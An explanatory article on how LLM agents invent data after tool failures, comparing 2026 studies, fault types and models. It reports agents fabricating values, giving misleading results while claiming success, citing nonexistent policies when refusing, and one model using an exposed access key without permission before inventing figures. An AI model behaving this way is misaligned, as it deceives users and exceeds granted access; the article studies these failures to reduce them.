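# Keeping LLM agents from inventing data when their tools fail: error signalling, retries, circuit breakers and fallbacks

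## What happens when a tool fails inside an agent pipeline

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. To look up yesterday's orders or send an email, it needs tools, which are databases, web services, file systems and other software it can call. An agent is an LLM that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it gives an answer. A pipeline is a chain of steps, some or all run by agents, in which each step uses the output of earlier ones.

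Tools can fail when a server goes down, permissions expire, or a database returns only half the rows of a query. The agent may then report that it could not get the data, or it may invent a plausible value that later steps treat as fact.

A fictional company emails its sales manager a report every morning. Step 1 fetches the previous day's 120 orders from a database. Step 2 adds up their amounts, which come to $54,300. Step 3 emails the total to the manager. An agent runs each step and passes the result to the next, and nobody looks at the total before the manager receives it.

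### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow the same basic cycle:

1. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request.
2. The model generates a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The response is either a final answer or a request for a tool call.
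3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it. The model itself runs nothing.
4. The harness appends the tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

In Codex the call and its result are two short records in JSON, a common text format for structured data. For step 1 of the sales report they might look like this:

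```
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_1",
 "name": "get_orders", "arguments": "{\"day\": \"yesterday\"}"}

{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_1",
 "output": "[{\"order\": 1, \"amount\": 410.00}, ...]"}
```

The model's only evidence of what happened in the database is the text the harness puts in the `output` field. Each new query to the model includes the earlier calls and results, so a wrong value from the first call is normally still in the prompt at the tenth.

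Bholani (2026) points out in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* that the agent toolkits from OpenAI and Anthropic pass a tool's error back to the model to reason about. Unless the harness has its own rules for handling errors, the text the model generates next determines whether the agent retries, looks for another source, gives up or makes something up.

### Why a missing value does not stop a language model

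In an ordinary program, step 2 would be a line of code that sums a list. If step 1 returned no list, that line would usually raise an error, and the program would halt unless a programmer had written code to catch the error. The manager would then get no report rather than a false one.

A language model has no equivalent of that halt. It generates a likely continuation of whatever prompt it receives, and when a request for a sales total is followed by an empty result, some likely continuations contain a dollar figure. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios* (2025) includes an extreme case in which the model wrote that it would wait for the tool result, kept generating where it should have stopped, and produced the result itself ("The tool has completed"). The text then broke down into a loop of repeated lines, which made the failure easy to spot, but an invented list of orders would have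 been much harder to notice.

Conventional software can also fail silently. Code that sums a column will total 80 rows without an error when there should be 120, and in most programming languages the sum of an empty list is zero. Bholani ran a conventional workflow with hand-written fallback routes through 19 scenarios, and in three of them, where several tools failed together, it failed without any error signal. With a language model, even an explicit failure, such as an error message, can end up as a finished-looking sentence with a number in it. But a model can sometimes flag 80 rows as too few, which simple summing code cannot do.

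### Two distinctions between failures

How a pipeline can handle a tool failure depends largely on whether the response shows that the call failed and whether repeating the call would work.

A signalled failure is reported in the response, for example by an error status or a timeout message. An unsignalled failure arrives with a success status, but its payload (the content the tool returns) is empty, cut short, stale, corrupted or wrong. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set with two signalled types, a server error and a timeout, and six unsignalled ones: corrupted, empty, redacted, out-of-date and truncated results, and results that lack the needed field. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction but calls the two kinds explicit and implicit. Its implicit failures include well-formed values that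 cannot be true, such as a negative stock count after a delayed inventory update.

A transient fault may clear on a retry, while a persistent fault recurs until someone repairs the cause. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) adds intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts. During a burst, an agent will have trouble telling an intermittent fault from a persistent one.

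The two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations. The error messages in the first row below come from the list that Zhu and colleagues used. The second row applies the same idea to the sales report.

| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Signalled | `{"status": 503, "message": "Service Temporarily Unavailable"}` | `{"status": 403, "message": "Access Forbidden"}` |
| Unsignalled | `{"status": 200, "rows": []}` while a copy of the database catches up; a minute later the same query returns 120 rows | `{"status": 200, "rows": [...]}` with 80 rows every time, because the tool drops everything after the first 80 |

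An error code hints at whether a failure will last. A 503 often clears, while a 403 usually persists until someone changes the permissions. An empty list gives no such hint, because it may come from a lagging copy of the database, a wrong date in the query, or a day with no orders, which isn't a failure. A call that hangs forever returns no status, but it becomes a signalled failure once the harness sets a time limit and reports the timeout to the model.

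Iannillo and colleagues mined 57,240 discussion threads from open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools. Of the failures they kept for their fault model, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were wrong or malformed results with no error, and 9.7% were delays or missing responses. About 91% were persistent, but they warn that bug reports over-represent persistent, reproducible failures. The 19.1% figure for wrong or malformed results is probably too low, since somebody has to notice a wrong value before reporting it.

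### What the agent can do next

Suppose the query in step 1 returns a success status but no rows on a day when the shop took 120 orders. The agent's run can end in several ways.

In a correct recovery, the agent still reaches the right total, perhaps by repeating the query or reading the same orders from a backup file. In an honest failure, it says it could not get the data and gives the true reason: "The order database returned no rows, so I cannot give a total." In a fabrication, it states as fact a value that the tool results do not support, such as "Yesterday's sales came to $51,870." In an unfaithful refusal, it withholds the total and cites a policy or limit that does not exist: "I am not authorised to share sales figures."

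Sethi and colleagues sort responses to a failed tool by four yes-or-no questions. Does the response present a value? Does it warn that the value may be unreliable? Does it decline to give one? If it declines, does the payload support the stated reason? Declining for a supported reason counts as an honest report, and declining for an unsupported one as an unfaithful refusal. A value without a warning is a fabrication, even when the agent has only copied out what the tool returned. In their example a bank's account service returns the balance as "#Zx!!", and "The current balance is #Zx!!" is as much a fabrication as "The current balance is $4,182.30." A value with a warning is a hedged answer, a category that turned out to be almost empty, with one case in 5,111 responses. Their main measure, the dishonest rate, adds the two misleading outcomes together:

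dishonest rate = (fabrications + unfaithful refusals) / all trials with a failed tool

Other researchers classify runs differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) grades each run as correct, fabricated or honest failure. Honest failure covers every run that states no result, even one with no answer at all, so it would also include an unfaithful refusal. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) is stricter about empty results. When a tool returned a null in place of a user's profile, Singh counted "I was unable to retrieve the profile" as honest and "there is no profile data available" as fabrication. The second answer is a fairly natural reading of a null, and Singh's fabrication rates include many answers like it. The stricter standard is still reasonable, because "There were no orders yesterday" would mislead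 the sales manager at least as badly as a wrong total.

Truncated data can lead an agent to report a false result even when it invents no figures. In one test by Kaynar and colleagues, a file read returned only half of a set of sales rows. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true total was $48,750. It had correctly added the rows it received but wrongly claimed that they were all the rows. The researchers call this mechanism silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without retrying or flagging it, and builds an answer on it.

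The outcomes also differ in how much someone can repair afterwards. If the agent reports the failure honestly, a later step or a person can still fetch the data some other way. Nothing prompts them to try if the agent fabricates the data. Singh argues that an unfaithful refusal does a different kind of damage, because the operator sees what looks like a privacy rule at work and doesn't notice the broken tool.

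A pipeline as a whole fails closed if it stops or reports missing data when a needed input is unavailable. The sales report would then say "No total today: the order database returned no rows", or the pipeline would send no report and alert an engineer. A pipeline fails open if it continues as if the input were there, in this case by emailing whatever figure step 2 produced. Graceful degradation is a middle course, in which the pipeline delivers the part of the task it can still do properly and states what is missing, as in "$35,900 from 80 of 120 orders; the other 40 could not be retrieved." This works only if the pipeline has a record that there should have been 120 orders.

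A pipeline that failed closed at every brief outage would leave the manager without a report on days when a second attempt would have worked. But when there is no other route to the data, stopping is the right result, and Zhu and colleagues score it as a success in their tests.

### Where the resilience patterns come from

The standard remedies for failing tools predate agents and come from distributed systems, in which programs on many machines depend on one another over a network. The usual reference is *Release It!* (2007) by the software engineer Michael Nygard, which Bholani credits with the circuit breaker, a wrapper that stops calls to a failing service for a time. Netflix then built such patterns into Hystrix, a software library released in 2012. Later documentation such as TChannel's *Circuit Breaking* cites both the book and the library. Netflix no longer develops Hystrix and recommends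 a successor, resilience4j, for new projects, but the patterns are still used.

Netflix faced cascading failures, in which one failing component brings down the components that depend on it. Each Netflix application had dozens of dependencies that could take it down, according to The Agile Admin's *Velocity 2013 Day 2 Liveblog* (2013), which contains notes on a talk by the Netflix engineer Ben Christensen. Dice Insights' *Netflix Gives Data Center Tools to Fail* (2012) reports that when a dependency failed, Netflix chose to give up features such as personalization so that films would keep streaming. In some cases Hystrix, Netflix's fault-tolerance library, would "fail silently" and return a null value.

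This trade-off is reasonable for a film service, because a viewer who gets a generic list of films instead of a personal one loses little and isn't misled. *Circuit Breaker*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, similarly suggests that when some data is unavailable, a program may show stale data "that's good enough to display".

These patterns were designed to protect availability, not truthfulness. The sample program that InfoQ (2012) printed to introduce Hystrix returns "Hello World" when the call succeeds and "Hello Fallback" when it fails, and the calling code receives a string in both cases. That is harmless on a web page, because a designer has decided in advance what the page shows when a value is missing. In the sales report, the substitute goes to a language model that must write a sentence containing a total. If step 1 falls back on last week's orders and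 returns them with a success status, the resilience layer has itself produced an unsignalled failure.

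## How often agents invent data after a tool failure

In three experiments from 2026, researchers made tools fail on purpose and counted how often the agent misled its user. Sethi and colleagues recorded a dishonest answer in 14.1% of trials, Kaynar and colleagues a fabrication in 17.3% of runs, and Singh a fabrication in 56.6%. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as an invention and what the agent could still do after the failure. The first two teams also compared types of failure, and both found the highest rates when a faulty response looked like a success.

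### Signalled and unsignalled failures

Sethi and colleagues built their test so that an honest failure was the only right outcome. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as the balance of a bank account or a patient's latest hemoglobin value. The questions cover 16 domains and eight failure types, with eight questions for each combination. Since the records are fictional, a model cannot know the answers from its training. Each trial ran as follows:

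1. The model received a system prompt, a description of one tool, and the question.
2. The test program forced it to call the tool, which returned an unusable payload.
3. The model could call the tool again on the next two turns, but got the same payload every time. After that it could make no more calls.
4. A second model read the question, the payload, the tool's description and the answer, and sorted the answer into one of the team's four categories, from honest report to fabrication.

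The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family, as the judge. Their main prompt, which they call the deployment prompt, resembled one a company might write and included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned. A neutral prompt left that instruction out.

The main results cover 688 of the 1,024 questions. The other 336 were outside the tool's described purpose, so an agent could truthfully answer "this tool cannot give me that", but the judge tended to mislabel that answer as an unfaithful refusal. A person checked ten of these labels and found all ten wrong.

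Under the deployment prompt, 97 of the 688 answers (14.1%) were dishonest, and all but one of those were fabrications. The rate was 10.2% under the neutral prompt. The table shows the rate of dishonest answers for each failure type, based on 86 trials per type.

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
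| Corrupted value | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date information | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |

With the deployment prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers after 172 signalled failures and 97 (18.8%) after 516 unsignalled ones. That gap is far too large to be chance, but the true rate after signalled failures may not be zero. Zero out of 172 is compatible with a true rate of 1% or 2%, and with the neutral prompt the model gave one dishonest answer for each of the two signalled types.

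The overall rate of 14.1% depends on the mix of failures, since six of the eight types were unsignalled. The same model would have a lower overall rate in a system where most failures come with an error message, as in the bug reports that Iannillo and colleagues collected. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 21% after the researchers allowed for similarities between questions in the same domain.

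The 45.3% may include answers like "The balance is [REDACTED]", because copying out a faulty payload counts as fabrication. A sales manager would notice that at once. The 18.6% for out-of-date information is more worrying for the sales report, because last week's total looks just like yesterday's.

Kaynar and colleagues tested agents on working software instead of canned responses. The agents had real files with access permissions, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. There were 30 tasks, each with a second route to the right answer, and the minimum number of tool calls per task ranged from two to seven. In each faulted run, one fault hit the first call that matched a preset target. Transient faults cleared on half of all retries, while persistent ones never cleared. Four agents each attempted every task three times under each fault that could apply to it, for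 a total of 2,100 faulted runs. A judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known correct one.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
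| Command ends with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data led to more than twice as many fabrications as any other fault, and it was the worst fault for all four agents. The real effect is probably larger than 38.3%, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. In some of these runs, for example, the query returned a single row, so there was nothing to cut.

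The two studies' results differ for signalled failures. Sethi's agents almost never misled anyone after an explicit error, but Kaynar's fabricated in 6% to 15% of such runs. The tasks probably account for much of this difference. Sethi's agent had one tool and one value to look up, so after an error it could do little except report it. Kaynar's agents could go on to search other files, combine what they found and arrive at a wrong total, which counts as a fabrication in that study. Sethi and colleagues conclude that an agent reports a failure honestly once it is told of it. This is well supported for simple lookups but less so for longer tasks.

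Kaynar and colleagues also conclude that fault type matters more than the model. In their data, fault type accounts for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and model choice for 3.8%. These figures support the ranking, but most of the variance comes from other factors. The particular task presumably matters a good deal.

### When the right answer is still within reach

Over all 2,100 runs, Kaynar's agents recovered the correct answer in 45.6%, fabricated in 17.3% and failed honestly in 37.1%. These rates varied widely between agents. The last column below, calculated from the others, gives the share of fabrications among the runs that did not reach the correct answer.

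| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, as a share of runs without a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 32% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar success rates. But when Haiku did not find the right answer, it asserted a wrong one about half the time, while DeepSeek did so about one time in six.

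This also explains why the overall rates from Sethi (14.1%) and Kaynar (17.3%) are less alike than they look. A run that recovers the right answer cannot end in a fabrication, and nearly half of Kaynar's runs recovered, while Sethi's agents had no way to do so. If Kaynar had blocked the second route in every task, some of the recovered runs would presumably have become fabrications and others honest failures, in unknown proportions.

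Kaynar's measure, by contrast, can overstate how often tool faults lead to invented data. It counts any wrong answer that the agent states as fact, and a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B sometimes gets a multi-step task wrong even when every tool works. The team also did 360 fault-free runs but published results only for the faulted ones, so readers can't subtract the ordinary mistakes. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. The 17.3% is therefore best read as the rate of confidently wrong answers on tasks with a planned fault, and the faults caused only some of those answers.

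*SSCBench* (2026), which examines how much such fault-injection tests can establish, points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though the agent saw contradicting evidence in only one of them. Suppose the sales agent receives 80 of the 120 orders. If it later reads a daily summary that lists 120, it has a fair chance to notice the gap, and a total based on 80 is a failure to use that evidence. If nothing it reads mentions 120, it can't detect the problem from the available data, however careful it is. A fabrication rate counts both runs the same way, although the second calls for a change to the pipeline more than for a better model.

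### What counts as an invention

Singh reports by far the highest fabrication rate. The experiment used 12 simulated business tools and tested four models on 30 routine requests with four faulty payloads, for 480 runs. The payloads were an empty list, a null, an unfamiliar error code in place of data, and a single record containing only an identifier. All four arrived with status 200, the standard web code for success. The system prompt was neutral and mentioned neither failures nor privacy. Of the 396 runs analysed, 56.6% were fabrications and 43.2% were honest. Only one was an unfaithful refusal, though these became more common when Singh added privacy wording to the prompt.

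The 57% can include runs in which the agent made up no figures, because Singh's instructions to the judge model list "no transactions found", presented as a real result, as an example of fabrication. A working ledger may well return an empty list with status 200 when an account has no transactions, so the agent could not tell an empty account from a failed tool. It is still reasonable to hold agents to this standard, but a tool that returns the same response in both cases is at least partly at fault.

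Sethi and colleagues found only 8.1% dishonest answers on empty results, even though they also count an agent reading missing data as zero or "none" as fabrication. The questions probably explain part of the gap. "None" is a normal reply to some of Singh's questions, such as a request for all the orders a customer placed in 2024, but an odd one to Sethi's, which ask for one exact value in a named record, such as an account balance. The two studies may also label similar answers differently. If an agent said "there is no data available for this account", Sethi's definitions would probably count the answer as honest, because the agent declines to give a value for a reason the empty payload supports, while Singh's judge marked a very similar answer as a fabrication.

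Singh and Sethi also tested different models. Singh used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024, while Sethi's main model is a year newer. Nobody has run the newer models through Singh's test, so how much model age contributes is unknown.

Singh left out 84 of the 480 runs, in most cases because the agent kept calling tools until it hit a step limit and never gave an answer. All but three of these runs came from the two Llama models, so leaving them out affects the comparison between models more than the overall result. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated data in 47 of its 63 analysed runs, which gives it the highest rate in the study, 74.6%. Across all 120 of its runs, the rate is 39%, the lowest of the four models. Counting all runs, the rate is 40% for Llama 3.3 70B, more than 50% for each of the two GPT models, and 47% overall. An agent that loops until something stops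 it is a nuisance and an expense for the operator, but it doesn't give anyone false information.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues argue that agents fabricate more often through silent ingestion, with no struggle, than after retrying a failing call several times and running low on steps. As evidence, they counted how often agents repeated the same visibly failing call when the fault was persistent.

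| Retries of the same visibly failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

In these figures, agents that retried three or more times nearly always admitted the failure eventually, which is evidence against the idea that repeated failure pushes agents to invent data.

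These figures are much weaker evidence that retrying prevents fabrication. A call that returns partial or malformed data does not visibly fail, so repeating it does not count as a retry. Runs with those two faults are therefore almost all in the top row, whatever the agent did, and one of the two faults has by far the highest fabrication rate. The published percentages imply that there were 648 such runs. If all of them are in the top row, the other 674 runs there have a fabrication rate of about 14%, not 20.7%. That is still higher than the bottom row's 7.0%, but the bottom row contains only nine fabrications.

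The kind of fault may explain part of what remains. When the tool refused access, with a permission error or a demand to log in, agents retried more often than when it returned partial data, and their fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however many times they tried. Because the agents decided for themselves whether to retry, retrying and reporting the problem may also have a common cause, since an agent that has noticed a problem is more likely to do both.

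For the partial and malformed data, the researchers separately counted how often the agent repeated the affected call. The fault fired in 609 runs, and in 554 of them (91%) the agent repeated the call at most once. Of those 554 runs, 27.8% ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues take the lack of repetition as a sign that the agent had accepted the data as valid. That was surely true in many runs, but an agent that distrusts a file can also turn to another source instead of rereading it, and more than 70% of these runs ended in a correct answer or an honest failure. In some of them the fault had altered nothing, so the agent was right to accept the data. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps.

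The team got better evidence from a follow-up experiment that kept the task and the failing call the same and changed only the payload. Agents fabricated about twice as often when they received misleading partial data as when they received a plain denial. Because the researchers controlled the payload, this result does not depend on which agents chose to retry. They also found more fabrication when agents had to act without first reasoning in writing. That finding and Sethi's split between signalled and unsignalled failures both fit the idea that agents fabricate because they don't notice the tool has failed.

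If silent ingestion is the main route to invented data, safeguards triggered by an error message will miss the worst cases. For example, a retry rule will not protect the sales report when the database returns 80 orders with a success status, because nothing in the response triggers a retry.

### Newer models and deployed agents

None of the three experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026, and Sethi and Kaynar worked mostly with small and mid-sized ones. Besides Gemini 2.5 Flash, Sethi and colleagues ran a reduced version of their test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and on two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. All three of these models fabricated more often with the deployment prompt than with the neutral one, by 6 to 17 percentage points, and the smaller models had higher rates. Better models seem to reduce the problem, but partial data was still a serious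 weakness. In Kaynar's study, even the agent that fabricated least, DeepSeek-V4, did so in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes a test for a related failure. The model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable, and the test counts how often the final message fails to acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

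These are large improvements, but a ratio alone doesn't show how common the remaining failures are. A tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage this kind of deception, so the products may do better than the model did in the test.

Anthropic's models have improved in a similar way. Claude Mythos Preview scored 84.8% on a test of honesty about missing capabilities, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the company's test results. Earlier models often wrote invented tool calls and results as if a database had really run. Mythos Preview instead reported that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

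Both companies tested agents with a missing tool, which is fairly easy to notice. This is closer to a signalled failure than to a database that returns two thirds of the rows, so it is unsafe to assume that a tenfold improvement on these tests carries over to incomplete results.

Invented data can also outlast the conversation. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents 200 reading, writing and searching tasks in fields such as medicine and law, with obstacles that included broken or missing tools. In one pattern, the agent cannot download a file, so it makes up the contents, saves them to disk unprompted and tells the user that the download succeeded. In a pipeline, the next step would open an ordinary-looking file with no trace of the failed download. Checking the agent's final message would not reveal the failure, since the agent reports success there.

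Evidence from deployed agents is mostly anecdotal. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a page on an independent website, collects user complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the most prominent one, a user reports that the model invented tool output, and even an instruction from the user, after some of a batch of simultaneous calls were cancelled or seemed to return nothing. The trigger resembles the empty payloads in the experiments. Such complaints suggest that agents also invent data in everyday use, but they can't show how often, because users don't file a report each time an agent handles a cancelled call correctly.

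## Choosing a model and an agent framework

Stronger models tend to reach the right answer more often after a tool fails, but even good ones often miss a failure that looks like a success. There is only weak evidence that the choice of agent framework, a ready-made harness such as LangChain or the OpenAI Agents SDK, affects how often agents invent data.

### Recovering from a failed tool

Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark called ToolMaze to measure how well agents work around a failed tool. It has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task needs a chain of at least five calls, which might include looking up a price, converting it to another currency and emailing the result. Of the 400 tasks, 100 have only one route to the goal, and the other 300 include at least one tool, or group of tools, that can replace another.

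Nine models attempted the tasks with working tools and then with four types of fault, which were either signalled or unsignalled and either transient or persistent. The researchers fixed the faulty responses in advance so every model faced the same ones. An agent counted as recovering if it retried past a transient fault, switched to another route after a persistent one, or stopped when no other route existed. The table shows the average recovery rate across the nine models when the system prompt warned them that tools might fail.

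| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Signalled | 81% | 38% |
| Unsignalled | 28% | 18% |

Recovery from transient faults was 54 percentage points lower when the fault was unsignalled than when it was signalled. For persistent faults, the gap was only 21 points because agents handled even the signalled ones badly. The average gap was 37 points.

The unsignalled faults in this test were also fairly easy to spot, because the LLM that generated them had to make each one detectable by common sense or basic logic. They include a price of −$50, Tokyo's weather in answer to a question about Beijing, and a count of ten next to a list of two items. A list of 80 plausible orders contains no such clue, so agents would presumably do worse on it. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) also found that faulty tool output was the main weak point for the seven models tested, ahead of confusing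 tool descriptions, unclear user requests and problems in the runtime environment.

The 100 tasks with a single route are the closest match to a pipeline that should fail closed. After a persistent signalled fault in these tasks, the only correct response is to stop and report it, as the sales agent should do if the database refuses access. With a standard prompt, the nine models did this in only 1% to 9% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 6%. Sonnet did better when another tool could directly replace the failed one (55%) or when the alternative was a different chain of several tools (23%). In one published example of the single-route failure, the agent received a permanent error and still called the later tools.

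The prompt was probably part of the problem, because it told agents to complete every sub-task and did not mention failures. When the prompt with the warning told them to stop and report any step that no available tool could accomplish, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped correctly in 60% of the tasks, up from 9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 21%. An agent also fails the test if it notices the problem but still calls a later tool, so not all of these failures are fabrications.

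Every model did better with the warning, but some gained far more than others. Across the four fault types, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 26% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only from 17% to 19% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open-weight model. Even Gemini remained well below the roughly 70% it achieved with working tools.

A ranking based on working tools can also mislead a buyer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate of the nine models when nothing failed, at 77%. When tools failed, it came fifth with the standard prompt, at 22%, and third with the warning, at 42%.

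### Larger models

Zhu and colleagues also compared recovery with model size, measured in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Across the six open-weight models tested, each tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 points more success on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 points more recovery from faults.

That ratio comes from a line fitted to six models from four developers, so training methods vary along the line as well as size. Two of the models, both from the Qwen3.5 family, have 35 and 397 billion parameters. With the standard prompt, their average recovery rates were 29.5% and 29.6%. With the warning, the rates were 32% for the smaller model and 35% for the larger. The two were also close on fault-free tasks, at 41.5% and 42.0% in one set of runs and 38.0% and 44.5% in another. An elevenfold increase in size therefore made little difference to recovery or fault-free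 performance in this family, and much of the slope probably reflects differences between developers.

Iannillo and colleagues tested size more directly with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models from OpenAI. The team placed a program called MCP-Injector between the agent and its tools, where it could alter or block responses. Both models attempted 25 tasks in three frameworks, with three repetitions under each of three conditions:

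1. The agent reached its tools directly.
2. MCP-Injector passed every response through unchanged.
3. MCP-Injector introduced faults in the proportions that the team had found in bug reports, so most were explicit and persistent.

An LLM judge scored the resulting 1,350 runs from 0 to 10. The average score for task completion fell from 8.08 with unchanged responses to 3.23 with faults. Unfinished runs scored zero, but they account for little of the drop. Among tasks that the agents finished under both conditions, the average still fell from 8.26 to 3.53.

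The researchers then compared what share of its fault-free score each model kept when tools failed. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to +0.37. The pooled scores imply that a typical run kept about 0.4 of its fault-free score, so the interval allows for the larger model keeping almost twice as much as the smaller one, or almost nothing. Iannillo and colleagues conclude that scale does not improve fault tolerance. Their experiment detected no benefit, but it could easily have missed a large one.

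These scores also do not measure how often agents invented data, because the judge did not reward honesty. In one run, the agent admitted that it could not query a map service and offered to try another approach, but scored zero on every measure. In another, the agent converted units from memory instead of calling the conversion tool, and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

In one experiment, a more capable model was much better at fixing the cause of an error. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented their agents from changing the permissions on a file they could not read. When the researchers lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4 raised its share of correct answers after a permission error from 9.7% to 81.9%. Llama-3.1-8B went from zero to only 4.2%, even though both agents received an error that identified the problem.

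However, an operator may not want an agent to repair its own access. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model answering routine questions about earnings in a California county. It found an exposed access key and used it without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it invented them and presented them as facts from a legitimate source. This was a single incident, not a test with a broken tool, but it shows that a capable agent can take unauthorized steps to get around an obstacle and still fabricate the answer.

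### How a failed run ends

Like DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, other models can have similar accuracy but fail in different ways. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 retail tasks in which the agent has to search a library of 1,665 tools for the ones it needs. In a harder version, the researchers replaced some of the useful tools with substitutes that returned an error, returned a wrong value without any error, or did a related but different job. At least one working route to the answer always remained.

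GPT-5.4 answered 51.9% of the questions correctly when nothing was blocked. Its accuracy fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when only the longest route remained. Of the three kinds of substitute compared, wrong values without an error harmed all four models the most. Agents used such a value as input to a later call in 42% of cases, but never used an error message this way.

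Liu and colleagues also looked at how four models' failed runs ended. The last two columns below show how often each model's failed runs ended in the way most common for that model.

| Model | Accuracy, nothing blocked | Usual ending of a failed run | Nothing blocked | Tools blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | Admits that it cannot give the answer | 77% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | Keeps searching and never reaches an answer | 91% | 85% |
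| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | Gives a wrong value | 59% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | Gives a wrong value | 82% | 72% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 11 points more accurate than GPT-5.4. But if these percentages hold for all of its failed runs, it gave a wrong value in about 22% of all tasks, compared with at most 11% for GPT-5.4. For the sales report, GPT-5.4 could easily be the better choice, because the manager can act on a missing total but may never notice a wrong one.

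The researchers treat GPT-5.4's tendency to give up as a weakness. That is fair in their test, because every task had a solution and the prompt stated this, but the same tendency is useful in a pipeline where the data may really be unavailable. Gemini 3.5 Flash's endless searching wastes money, but a harness can impose a time limit and report the timeout as a signalled failure.

In most of the conditions that Liu and colleagues tried, each model's failed runs usually ended the same way, and blocking tools mainly changed how often the model failed. A buyer can therefore learn a good deal about a model from a modest number of failed runs. Telling agents to keep exploring each time they were about to finish with a wrong answer raised most models' scores by less than five points.

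### Using what a working tool returns

An agent can also state a wrong value when its tools work. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions that required a tool, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. The tool always returned a usable value that differed from what the model was likely to remember, such as an unexpected share price, and a correct answer had to use the returned value. Another 250 questions needed no tool.

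The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result properly in 86.3% of the tool questions, and the worst, Llama-3.1-8B, did so in 47.3%. For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the most common failure was not making a valid tool call. Two further models, which Soni left out of the main ranking, made no valid calls to the tools they needed, yet they sometimes gave plausible figures and named a tool as the source. Software problems may have contributed in one of the two cases. Someone reading only the answer could not tell that no call was made, but a log of tool calls would show it.

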